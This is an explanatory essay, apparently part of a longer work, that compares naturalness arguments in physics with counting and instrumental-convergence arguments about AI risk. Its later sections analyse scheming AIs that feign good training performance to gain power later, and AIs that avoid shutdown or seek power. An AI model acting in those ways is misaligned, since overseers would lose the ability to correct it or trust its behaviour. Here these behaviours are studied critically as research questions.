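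*A new connection between WIMP dark matter and the hierarchy problem* (2025) proposes that new fermions make the vacuum unstable at energies near 1 TeV, and that cosmological selection keeps the Higgs mass near this limit. If the fermions also make up dark matter, the dark matter particle should weigh at least about 1.1 TeV.

Peskin is "very cool" towards both selection and early-universe explanations. He thinks theorists add spinless fields too freely, and that the value of the Higgs field should have a physical cause connected to other particles. He also worries that many of these explanations give no reason to expect new particles at energies a future collider could reach.

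### Links between high and low energies

In effective field theory, physicists treat the constants at high energy as independent inputs and calculate what happens at lower energies. If gravity links high and low energies, many combinations of constants that physicists counted as possible may be impossible.

Giudice (2017), in *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era*, gives a reason to suspect such a link. Normally, higher-energy collisions reveal shorter distances. But a collision with enough energy should form a black hole, whose radius is proportional to its energy, so adding more energy reveals less about short distances. *Light scalars in light of UV/IR mixing* (2025) uses the same reasoning to argue that it is meaningless to speak of particles much heavier than the Planck scale, since nobody could distinguish one from a black hole of the same mass. The estimate of the Higgs mass assumed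 that very short distances affect the mass in the ordinary way.

Giudice also discusses evidence from string theory that quantum gravity rules out many theories that look consistent at low energy. Some physicists have suggested that quantum gravity rules out a Standard Model with a much larger weak energy scale. When Giudice wrote, the general rules behind this suggestion were unproven, but nobody had found a counterexample in string theory.

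This explanation might also account for the cosmological constant, for which naturalness estimates are off by far more. Giudice expects physicists will have to solve the two problems together. But the proposals are much less developed than supersymmetry was before the LHC. The black-hole example shows that the ordinary separation between energies can fail, but not that this failure would make the Higgs boson light.

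Williams draws a less drastic distinction between naturalness and effective field theory. According to a passage quoted in *A philosopher's take on “naturalness” in particle physics* (2019), a post on Hossenfelder's blog, naturalness demands "a more stringent autonomy of scales" than effective field theory strictly entitles physicists to expect. The theory's constants can absorb even large effects from heavy particles, so the Standard Model could still work at low energy even if the Higgs mass were very sensitive to high-energy physics.

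Williams also separates this autonomy from the idea that a theory's constants should be statistically likely. Selection in a multiverse could make our Higgs mass likely among observers, but the mass would remain just as sensitive to physics at high energies. Someone who valued naturalness for keeping energy scales separate would still lose that separation.

### No problem to solve

In *The LHC has broken physics, according to this philosopher*, Hossenfelder (2019) denies that the Higgs mass needs any of these explanations. Nobody can observe the bare mass term or the quantum correction separately, and the Standard Model has accounted for all the LHC's data. She had already argued that the probabilities have no basis because nobody can sample other sets of constants. She thinks physicists do better to work on theories that contradict each other or the data, because nature has never turned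 out to be inconsistent but has often failed to match physicists' ideas of beauty.

The null results fit this view, but they also fit most of the other explanations. Discovering superpartners would not refute it, since an unsound argument can still reach a true conclusion. Giudice replies that ruling out the expected solutions does not remove the problem, just as a doctor who cannot find the right diagnosis cannot declare the patient healed. His comparison assumes that there is a problem to solve, which is easier to defend if heavier particles exist.

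### Wallace's argument from statistical mechanics

The philosopher David Wallace thinks that rejecting naturalness altogether would have far wider consequences than particle physicists realise. He argues in *Naturalness and Emergence* (2019) that physicists assume there is no extreme fine-tuning whenever they derive the behaviour of a large system from the laws governing its parts.

The clearest case is statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of heat and gases by the motions of molecules. Suppose a partition confines a gas to the left half of a box. When someone removes the partition, the gas spreads out. But the laws of motion also work in reverse, so if every molecule's velocity were then exactly reversed, the gas would return to the left half. The laws alone do not exclude states that behave like this, but physicists set them aside because they require an extraordinarily precise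 arrangement of the molecules.

If each gas molecule is equally likely to be in either half of the box, the chance of finding 106 molecules all on the left is about 1 in 10<sup>32</sup>. That is close to the tuning of the Higgs mass in the hierarchy problem if the Standard Model holds up to the Planck scale, and a real box of gas contains vastly more molecules. Wallace concludes that if naturalness simply fails in particle physics and cosmology, "there can be no reliable methodological argument for assuming" naturalness arguments elsewhere.

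Hossenfelder objects that Wallace confuses the state of a system with the constants in its laws. Physicists can prepare many boxes of gas and check whether the assumed distribution of molecules gives correct predictions, which it does. But they have only one set of constants, and the distribution they assumed for those gave bad predictions. As Profumo observed, the laws of motion also single out a suitable weighting for the gas, but no known law does so for the constants.

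These are real differences, but they don't fully answer Wallace. A box of gas is the product of earlier events that trace back to the initial state of the universe, and physicists have only one of those too. The philosophy paper *Should ‘Special’ Initial Conditions be Explained?* discusses the complaint that we cannot assign probabilities to initial conditions because we don't know how often each would occur if the world were rerun. Anyone who rejects probabilities for the constants solely because there is only one universe should also reject probabilities for its initial state, and many explanations in statistical mechanics use those probabilities.

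It is better to separate the cases by how often each assumption has been tested. Statistical mechanics relies on an assumption about the universe's initial state that correctly predicts the behavior of every gas, melting ice cube and cooling cup of coffee. An assumption about the distribution of constants has produced only a few predictions, with mixed results. The success of statistical mechanics is a reason to keep trusting its assumptions, even if the Higgs mass turns out to be fine-tuned. So Wallace has a strong argument against banning all such weightings, but a weaker one for thinking that a failure in particle physics should make us doubt statistical mechanics.

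### How the principle gained and lost support

Many physicists found the case for applying naturalness to the Higgs mass convincing, even though it was uncertain. Fischer (2023), in *Naturalness and the Forward-Looking Justification of Scientific Principles*, argues that the principle gained credibility from the theories it had inspired. Physicists used naturalness to motivate theories such as supersymmetry at LHC energies, and as these theories proved workable and promising, naturalness looked like a better guide.

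Fischer thinks the two could legitimately support each other, despite the apparent circularity, because each also had independent support. Theorists constructed the first supersymmetric theory in four dimensions in 1974, several years before anyone proposed using supersymmetry to solve the hierarchy problem. Supersymmetry also offered unification and a dark matter candidate. Attempts to build natural theories could have failed early, for example by leading to contradictions or conflicting with existing data.

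That is a fair defence of pursuing the theories, but it gives only limited evidence that naturalness holds in our universe. A consistent theory with light superpartners shows that the Higgs mass could be small without a close cancellation. Only experiments could show that the world works this way, and when the LHC found no new particles beyond the Higgs, naturalness lost much of the support it had drawn from those theories.

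Fischer traces the change through Giudice's writing. In 2008, Giudice warned that a failure of naturalness would undermine the philosophy behind effective field theory. By 2014 he described naturalness as useful but not necessary for effective field theories to be consistent, and in 2017 he wrote of a "post-naturalness era". Fischer thinks other accounts explain only half of this history. If naturalness were essential to modern physics, its apparent failure should have made the problem more urgent, yet many theorists stopped relying on it. Treating naturalness as only a matter of taste makes it harder to explain why it was so influential, or why it took an experiment to weaken it.

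Fischer offers this as one part of the explanation and takes no position on whether naturalness is true. He also notes that the principle had critics well before the null results. Guido Altarelli, a leading theorist at CERN, was sceptical of the new theories. Giudice recalls that the experimental physicist Fabiola Gianotti asked at a breakfast in October 2003 what the LHC would find, and Altarelli answered that it would find only the Higgs boson.

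## How do AI risk arguments appeal to generic goals?

Some of the best-known arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous start from the range of goals an AI could have. Proponents reason that most of these goals would bring an AI into conflict with humans, and that a real AI's goals will probably be typical in this respect. This is a genericity-based prediction, so it needs the same four parts as the naturalness argument: a space of possibilities, a weighting, a shared feature and a reason to treat the actual case as a draw from that space.

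### The space of possible minds

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, asked readers to imagine a map of every possible mind. All humans fit into a tiny dot on the map because they share a basic brain design. According to Arbital's online reference entry *Mind design space is wide*, "artificial intelligence" names everything outside that dot, so it makes little sense to ask what AIs are like, as if they were a foreign tribe.

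Yudkowsky made the space more definite by considering all designs that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly two to the trillionth power of these, and any one of them could disprove a claim about all designs or prove a claim that at least one has some property. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will share human motives. The argument doesn't require weighting the designs, because it concerns only what is possible.

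Predicting what an AI will probably want requires a weighting over possible goals. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, quotes later statements that make such predictions. One is that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing we consider worthwhile. (A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it.) Another is that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however developers train it. The shared feature in these statements is a lack of values compatible with human ones. The words "randomly generated" suggest a weighting spread evenly over possible goals.

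Gyges compares this argument to a creationist argument about proteins. Only a tiny fraction of possible proteins work, but evolution finds them because it keeps helpful changes and because working proteins resemble one another. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and train new ones on human data. This is a strong objection to weighting all possible minds equally, but it doesn't establish which weighting to use instead, and Gyges accepts that an AI's goals could be very unlike ours.

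### Instrumental convergence

An AI could have strange goals without being dangerous. To explain why such goals might make it dangerous, people usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the claim that a wide range of final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. Stephen Omohundro defended a version of this claim in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in 2012. Bostrom's list of intermediate goals includes survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources.

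Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, we can't infer an AI's final goal from how intelligent it is. Bostrom uses these two ideas to sketch an argument that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence.

Bostrom claims that the intermediate goals help across a wide range of final goals and situations. The space in this argument therefore consists of pairs of a final goal and a situation, and the shared feature is that the intermediate goals help. Bostrom says "a wide range" instead of specifying how to weight the pairs. This matters little if the intermediate goals help in nearly every pair, because almost any weighting then gives the same answer.

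However, something can be useful and still not be worth its cost. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stockpiling resources first would just delay the milk. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals.
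- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, but an argument for catastrophe requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

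### Carlsmith's counting argument

Scheming means performing well in training in order to gain power later for other goals. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines how likely this is. Carlsmith assumes that developers train models with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps to improve its score.

Suppose the training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is one stretch of training. Models with various goals would score well:

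- a model that wants gold coins in the episode
- a model that wants something closely tied to those coins
- a model that wants the reward itself
- a schemer, which wants something beyond the episode and collects coins so that it will have power later.

Models other than schemers need fairly specific goals to score highly. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, provided that scheming is a good strategy for getting them. In this sense, more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers than non-schemers.

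Carlsmith's space is much smaller than Yudkowsky's because it contains only models that get high reward. This restriction addresses the objection that people can select for rare outcomes. Most arrangements of car parts are not a working car, but people build cars by selecting the right arrangement. Carlsmith grants that training selects for high reward but argues that this may not be enough.

In the strict version of the argument, SGD will probably produce a schemer because possible schemers outnumber possible non-schemers. This assumes that every individual model is equally likely to result from training, which Carlsmith doubts. In a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still eat at a Mexican restaurant. SGD might similarly favour non-schemers as a class, perhaps because scheming takes extra reasoning.

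Carlsmith also shows how quickly selection could overcome a large numerical advantage for schemer goals. If there were 2<sup>100</sup> schemer goals (about 10<sup>30</sup>) for every other goal, and each training step could halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps' worth of selection against schemers would offset that ratio. A large training run may have more than a million steps. The ratio is invented, though, and the calculation works only if training does select against schemers.

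The hazy version is the one Carlsmith finds persuasive, though he calls it "unprincipled and informal". He argues that many goals could lead to scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to think training will avoid it. The number of goals still matters in this version. For example, Carlsmith gives little weight to the possibility that a model performs well because it wants its developers to get raises, since so few goals lead to it.

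Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has had standard training on long, varied, real-world tasks. He describes the number as a gut estimate. It reflects his views about training and about whether scheming would help the model achieve its goals, as well as the number of goals that could lead to scheming. AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* draws on how neural networks learn to argue that counting such goals should not raise anyone's estimate.

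| Argument | Space | Weighting | Shared feature | Reason to treat a real AI as a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind space | All possible minds or goals | Even, by implication | Values incompatible with ours | Intelligence doesn't determine goals |
| Instrumental convergence | Final goals and situations | "A wide range" | The same intermediate goals help | We don't know the AI's final goals |
| Strict counting argument | Models that get high reward | Every model equally likely | Scheming | Reward doesn't separate these models |
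| Hazy counting argument | Models that get high reward | None stated exactly | Scheming | We know too little about training to rule it out |

### Values that are close enough

Almost no possible goals are identical to ours, and we can say this without assigning weights to possible goals. Suppose a goal consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, each measuring how much some aspect of the world matters, and pretend that all humans agree on the numbers. Human values are then a single point, and differing from them is generic in the topological sense, just as a ≠ b is generic in Wells's two-number model.

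But an AI may not need exactly our values to be safe. If it is safe whenever each of its numbers is within 0.05 of ours, the safe goals fill a small box around our point. The inside of the box is an open region, like the strip of near-cancellations in Wells's model, so we need a weighting to say how rare safe goals are.

With an even weighting, the box contains one goal in ten billion. If training instead sets each number with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 88 percent of the resulting goals land in the box. With 100 numbers instead of ten, the fraction in the box is 10<sup>−100</sup> under the even weighting and about 29 percent under the concentrated one. The fraction therefore depends on how accurate training is and how many numbers have to be right. Nobody knows how large the region of safe goals is, and it may shrink as an AI gains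 power and small errors start to matter more.

An argument that counts goals still needs a way to weight them. Gallow proves that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of goals seems to need a measure rather than a count. He adds that a real computer allows only finitely many parameter settings, which someone could in principle count. But we would still need a reason to think each setting is equally likely.

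### A choice between one outcome and three

Suppose an AI can either let its operators switch it off, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and bring about whichever of outcomes B, C and D it prefers. We don't know its goal, so we draw one at random from a probability distribution that is symmetric and continuous. Symmetric means swapping the values of different outcomes never makes a goal more or less likely. Continuous here means ties between outcomes have probability zero.

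Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the AI's favourite. A is the favourite a quarter of the time, so the AI prefers to stay on with probability 3/4. If staying on made a thousand outcomes available, the probability would be 99.9 percent. In a comparison between A and any one of the other outcomes, the AI is equally likely to prefer either. Staying on has the advantage because A has to beat all of the others.

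The result requires no other information about the weighting, but it does require symmetry, and developers try to break that symmetry by training an AI to have some goals and not others. Suppose they succeed with probability w in giving the AI a goal that ranks A highest, and otherwise its goal is a symmetric draw. The probability that it prefers to stay on is then

(1 − w) × 3/4.

This probability falls below one half when w exceeds 1/3. It is 7.5 percent when w is 0.9, and zero when all the weight is on goals that favour A. Training that accidentally favoured B would push the probability above 3/4.

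### Turner's theorem about "most" reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result of this kind. It uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns as much reward as possible.

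"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A state's power is roughly the best reward an agent could get from then on, taken as a weighted average across reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about the long run. A state the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, while a state from which it can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3.

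They define "most" using permutations, which keep the same list of rewards but change which states get them. Suppose A, B, C and D have rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1. The AI then does best by letting its operators switch it off, which leads to A. If we swap the rewards of A and B, it does best by staying on. The same swap works for every reward function that favours A, so staying on is best in at least as many permutations as switching off. Here it is best in 18 of the 24, because A has the highest reward in only 6.

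The main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes that don't overlap with the agent's other options, where the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller. Among all the permuted versions of any weighting over reward functions, at least as many make the larger set more likely to be optimal as make the smaller set more likely.

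Models of this type often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In Turner and colleagues' example, the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

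The theorem applies to every weighting, including one concentrated on A, and this is consistent with the reversal in the example. A weighting under which A is certainly worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0 has four permuted versions, one for each outcome. Three of them favour staying on, and the theorem counts all four equally. It doesn't establish which of the four describes the AI that developers will build.

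Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions of a reward function may be more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good one. But they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also note that agents trained in complex environments rarely behave optimally. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense.

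Even in these models, the option that gives more power is not always optimal for most reward functions, because seeking power can mean taking a longer route to reward. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a case in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3. When rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time.

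### Tarsney's conditions

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what we can predict if we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. His agents move through a finite series of choices and chance events towards one of at least three final outcomes. They can have any utility function over these outcomes, and they maximise its expected value. Tarsney considers every weighting over utility functions that meets three conditions:

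- **Symmetry:** swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely.
- **Regularity:** every region of possible utility functions with nonzero volume has a nonzero probability, so we don't rule out any type of goal in advance.
- **Non-uniformity:** utility functions that value all outcomes equally have probability zero, because an agent with one would have nothing to pursue.

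He doesn't assume that the weighting is even or that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. One option can offer a wider range than another in several senses, and these support predictions of different strengths.

| The more powerful option offers | Chance that a random agent chooses it over the other |
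|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | Above 50 percent |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to adjust each in any direction | 100 percent |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | At least 50 percent |
| A relabelled copy, with room to adjust each lottery in any direction | Above 50 percent |

The 100 percent result is the strongest form of instrumental convergence, since it holds under every weighting that meets the conditions. Unless an agent values everything equally, it can improve any lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney thinks survival often comes close to this case, because an agent that stays alive can usually get the results of being dead by doing nothing. But real choices nearly always involve giving up something that another option offers.

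A relabelled copy gives a weaker result because extra options may be of no use. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between a relabelled copy of that lottery, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and a more extreme version, with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Despite the extra option, every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up and every agent with the opposite preference goes down, so the odds of going up or down are even.

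Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will choose. With ten possible outcomes, his proof compares these two powers:

- **Removal:** the agent excludes one outcome, and the other nine are equally likely.
- **Boosting:** the agent raises one outcome's probability to 25 percent, and the other nine are equally likely.

Agents that are content with every outcome but one do better with removal, which guarantees them a good outcome, whereas boosting leaves a chance of about 8 percent that they get the bad one. Agents that want only one particular outcome do better with boosting, which gives them a 25 percent chance of it instead of 11 percent. A symmetric weighting can put almost all its weight on either type. We therefore can't say which power most agents prefer without knowing whether they are easy or hard to please, and we can't infer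 that from our ignorance of their goals.

Near-absolute power is an exception. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position would serve its goals better, whatever they are, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about AIs with a good chance of gaining such power, unless their prospects are already very good or seeking power has serious drawbacks. It may be of little use for understanding AIs in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it is risky.

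### Gallow's objections

Gallow also assumes random goals but thinks this assumption gives Bostrom's conclusion weak support at best. In Gallow's model, all possible worlds have the same expected value to the agent, each world's value is as likely to be above that average as below it, and the values are independent. So for any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. An AI that faces a simple choice between acquiring resources and not acquiring them is as likely to choose one as the other.

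With three or more acts or a series of choices, Gallow finds that random goals favour:

- acts that leave less to chance
- acts that preserve the agent's desires, in many simple cases
- acts that allow more choices later.

The preference for leaving less to chance also requires assuming that values are normally distributed. An act with uncertain results averages over many worlds, so its expected value tends to be middling. An act with a definite result is more often the best or the worst option. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, their probabilities of being the best are 38, 33 and 29 percent.

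The preference for later choices produces the 3/4 in the example with four outcomes, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a preference for survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Many more plans begin with Russian roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random goals that picks a plan and keeps to it will probably play.

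However, strong convergence is possible even if an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. If 999 out of 1,000 equally likely plans begin with acquiring resources, the agent will almost certainly acquire them, even though it is as likely to prefer the one exception to any particular alternative as the reverse. The strength of convergence depends on how many plans include the step, which depends on the decision the agent faces. Gallow sees a natural way to weight desires but none to weight decisions, which leaves Bostrom's "wide range of situations" without a weighting too.

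In a reply to critics of a draft, Gallow asked which distribution over desires they would use instead. Tarsney's conditions are one answer, and they favour some forms of power. His results also depend on agents caring only about final outcomes, whereas Gallow's agents can care about how they reach them. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi, for example, might prefer not to interrupt its calculation to seize resources. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should think it no more likely to dislike seeking power than to enjoy it. He adds that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power should worry us.

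Other philosophers have challenged different steps of Bostrom's argument. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

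### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown would make an AI harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but the theorem doesn't show that it would try. Power in the theorem's sense is also just the ability to achieve one's goals, which an AI could want in order to save the whales.

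Tarsney likewise leaves open whether an AI's power has to come at our expense. For example, if several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, they all have absolute power over the toppings. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't defer to one another. Anyone arguing from the theorem to catastrophe therefore also has to argue that an AI's goals will conflict with ours, which the theorem doesn't show.

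Thorstad next objects that the threat would be easy to remove if the number of states determined what an AI does. Developers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an AI can move around in but never leave. If 97 such states replaced outcome A in the earlier example, 97 percent of symmetrically drawn goals would favour entering Dreamland.

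A sophisticated AI would presumably see that all these states are much the same. Thorstad replies that, in that case, we can't predict that it will avoid shutdown merely because shutdown is one state among many. The most promising defence is that an AI's goals will probably concern the outside world, where staying on makes a real difference to what it can achieve. That is plausible, but it is a substantive assumption about AI goals, and the appeal to symmetry was meant to avoid such assumptions.

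Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values would make him prefer robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime. He thinks an AI with some capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training would be in a similar position.

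This is a strong objection to treating all permutations as equally likely, but it is less effective against Carlsmith, who counts only models that already get high reward. Thorstad's upbringing gave him many reasons to prefer helping to robbing, whereas a schemer and a model with the intended goal could behave identically throughout training. How SGD selects among models with the same reward would then determine which one training produces, and the theorems about power don't cover that.

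## What do trained AI systems show about those predictions?

Trained neural networks do not behave like random draws from all the functions that fit their training data. This undermines the strict counting argument, in which every high-scoring model is equally likely. But networks also learn things their developers did not intend, and experiments have not yet shown how likely training is to produce a schemer.

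### The counting argument for overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope apply the counting argument to overfitting in a 2024 essay for AI Optimists. A network overfits if it matches its training examples but fails on new ones. To succeed on new examples, it has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitted network can do anything outside its training data. Far more functions therefore overfit than generalise, so the counting argument implies that training should almost always produce a network that overfits. Before the success of deep learning, people commonly expected this of any model with more parameters than training examples.

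Belrose and Pope use the example of a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The training data contained 992 pairs, which leaves about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> functions that get all of those right. If we picked one of these functions at random, the chance that it would also add most other pairs correctly is roughly

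2<sup>n</sup> / 19,999<sup>n/2</sup>,

where n is 100 million. That is about 1 in 10<sup>185,000,000</sup>, yet real networks do generalise to new pairs. The argument also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can compute more functions, but wider networks usually generalise better.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by rewarding a network for failing on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks classified the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 percent on new examples, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent on the same task, even though poisoned networks lay close to the one it found.

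### Indifference about goals

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability by default. The principle works for the faces of dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. It fails for their orientations in space because dice almost never come to rest on a corner. If the only possibilities are "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a probability of one half.

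A May 2026 post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, makes the same objection with a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random chord. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose it:

- 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle
- 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it
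- 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

Each method spreads the probability evenly over something. "A random goal" is ambiguous in the same way until someone specifies the process that produces goals.

A commenter objected that the ambiguity hardly matters, because friendly goals get a tiny share under almost any weighting without specific information built in. The post's author replied, much as Gyges does with proteins, that selection can produce rare outcomes. Hardly any of the DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. The author added that nobody knows how hard it would be to set up training that selects for friendliness in the same way.

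Some philosophers apply the principle of indifference only to things that explain other things. This restricted principle could rescue the counting argument if an AI had a separate "goal slot" whose contents explained its behaviour. We could then be indifferent about its goals without being indifferent about how it behaves on new examples. Belrose and Pope think AIs will instead learn many habits that depend on context, and that a goal is a summary people use to describe those habits.

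They imagine a hospital system that generates many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the system would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever. It would not blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery, even though that would prevent lawsuits. Carlsmith objects that goals sometimes explain behaviour in a stronger sense. Someone may buy a plane ticket because they want to go to New York and have worked out that the flight will get them there. His 25 percent estimate for scheming assumes AIs that pursue goals in roughly this way.

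Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. This seems too confident. A bad argument for scheming gives us no reason to expect it, but a probability that low requires evidence that training disfavours it. They offer some, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little. This counts against scheming because a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on noticing a small sign that it could get away with it. They left a full discussion for later.

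### Replies to the overfitting argument

Carlsmith replied that a guess can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. If all we know is that Bob ate out in Carlsmith's hypothetical town, which has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess. The town also has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, and we then learn that Bob played golf last week. That tells us something about his taste in leisure but little about his taste in food.

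SGD's success in avoiding overfitting is evidence against scheming only if overfitting and scheming have something in common. An overfitted network fails on new examples, but a schemer need not, since it pursues the same goal during and after training. Carlsmith adds that a bias towards simple functions may prevent overfitting, and that this bias might favour schemers, whose goals can be very simple. But he agrees that direct evidence about what SGD favours would quickly outweigh any argument from counting goals.

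Other defenders of counting arguments say that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger agrees that counting functions doesn't work, and instead counts the programs or parameter settings that implement them. Suppose each program is written in a string of N bits, and the computer ignores any bits after the program ends. If a rule takes k bits to write, the other N − k bits can be anything, so a fraction 2<sup>−k</sup> of all strings encode that rule. Suppose a rule for a straight line takes 100 bits, while memorising a set of points on the line takes 1,000. The line then has 2<sup>900</sup>, or about 10<sup>271</sup>, times as many strings as all the ways of memorising the points combined, whatever those programs do away from the points.

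A counting argument weighted by simplicity, then, correctly predicts that networks generalise, but what it predicts about goals is less clear. One commenter on the essay doubted that counting still contributes anything once possibilities are weighted by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though almost all possible guesses about the bias are wrong.

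Another commenter replied that a program with an arbitrary goal could be simpler than a helpful one, because a program that takes its goal from whatever bits come next is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. Most of the goals it could end up with would be bad. But the commenter acknowledged that deception takes extra computation, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story. A weighting that penalises slow programs would therefore favour honesty to some extent. Simplicity alone does not settle the matter, because we would also have to know which kind SGD prefers.

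Someone could also reply that networks generalise today partly because researchers spent years learning how to train them. On this view, it would have been reasonable to expect the first networks to overfit, just as it is reasonable now to expect trouble with scheming, for which nobody has comparable techniques. This seems partly right, and scheming would be harder to correct by trial and error. Researchers can detect overfitting by testing a network on examples they held back from training, and can then try something else, but a capable schemer would pass such a test. Still, technique cannot fully explain generalisation, because even networks chosen at random from those that fit the data generalise to some extent.

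### Estimating the weighting

AI researchers can train a network repeatedly, whereas physicists have only one set of constants to study. The researchers draw the network's starting parameters from a known random distribution and then apply a known training procedure. For *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each task, each from a new random start, until it classified all the training examples correctly. They then recorded how each network classified a set of test examples, and estimated the probability of each pattern of answers from how often it appeared. These estimates provide the kind of weighting that the arguments about goals lack, but so many repetitions are practical only for small networks.

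Scherlis and Belrose (2025) write in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that these results suggest SGD selects functions roughly as often as random sampling would. That supports the volume hypothesis, the idea that networks generalise mainly because good solutions take up more of parameter space than bad ones.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume around a single trained network. Their method has these steps:

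1. Start at the trained network's parameters and move away in a random direction.
2. Find the distance r at which the network's outputs have changed by more than a small, fixed amount.
3. Repeat this for many directions and combine the distances into a volume.

If all parameter values have equal weight, the volume is

V = (S/n) × average of r<sup>n</sup>,

where n is the number of parameters and S is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The power n makes this hard to estimate. With a million parameters, a direction that is 1 percent longer than another counts about 10<sup>4,321</sup> times as much. A few rare, long directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample will usually miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by using information from the training process to look for long directions.

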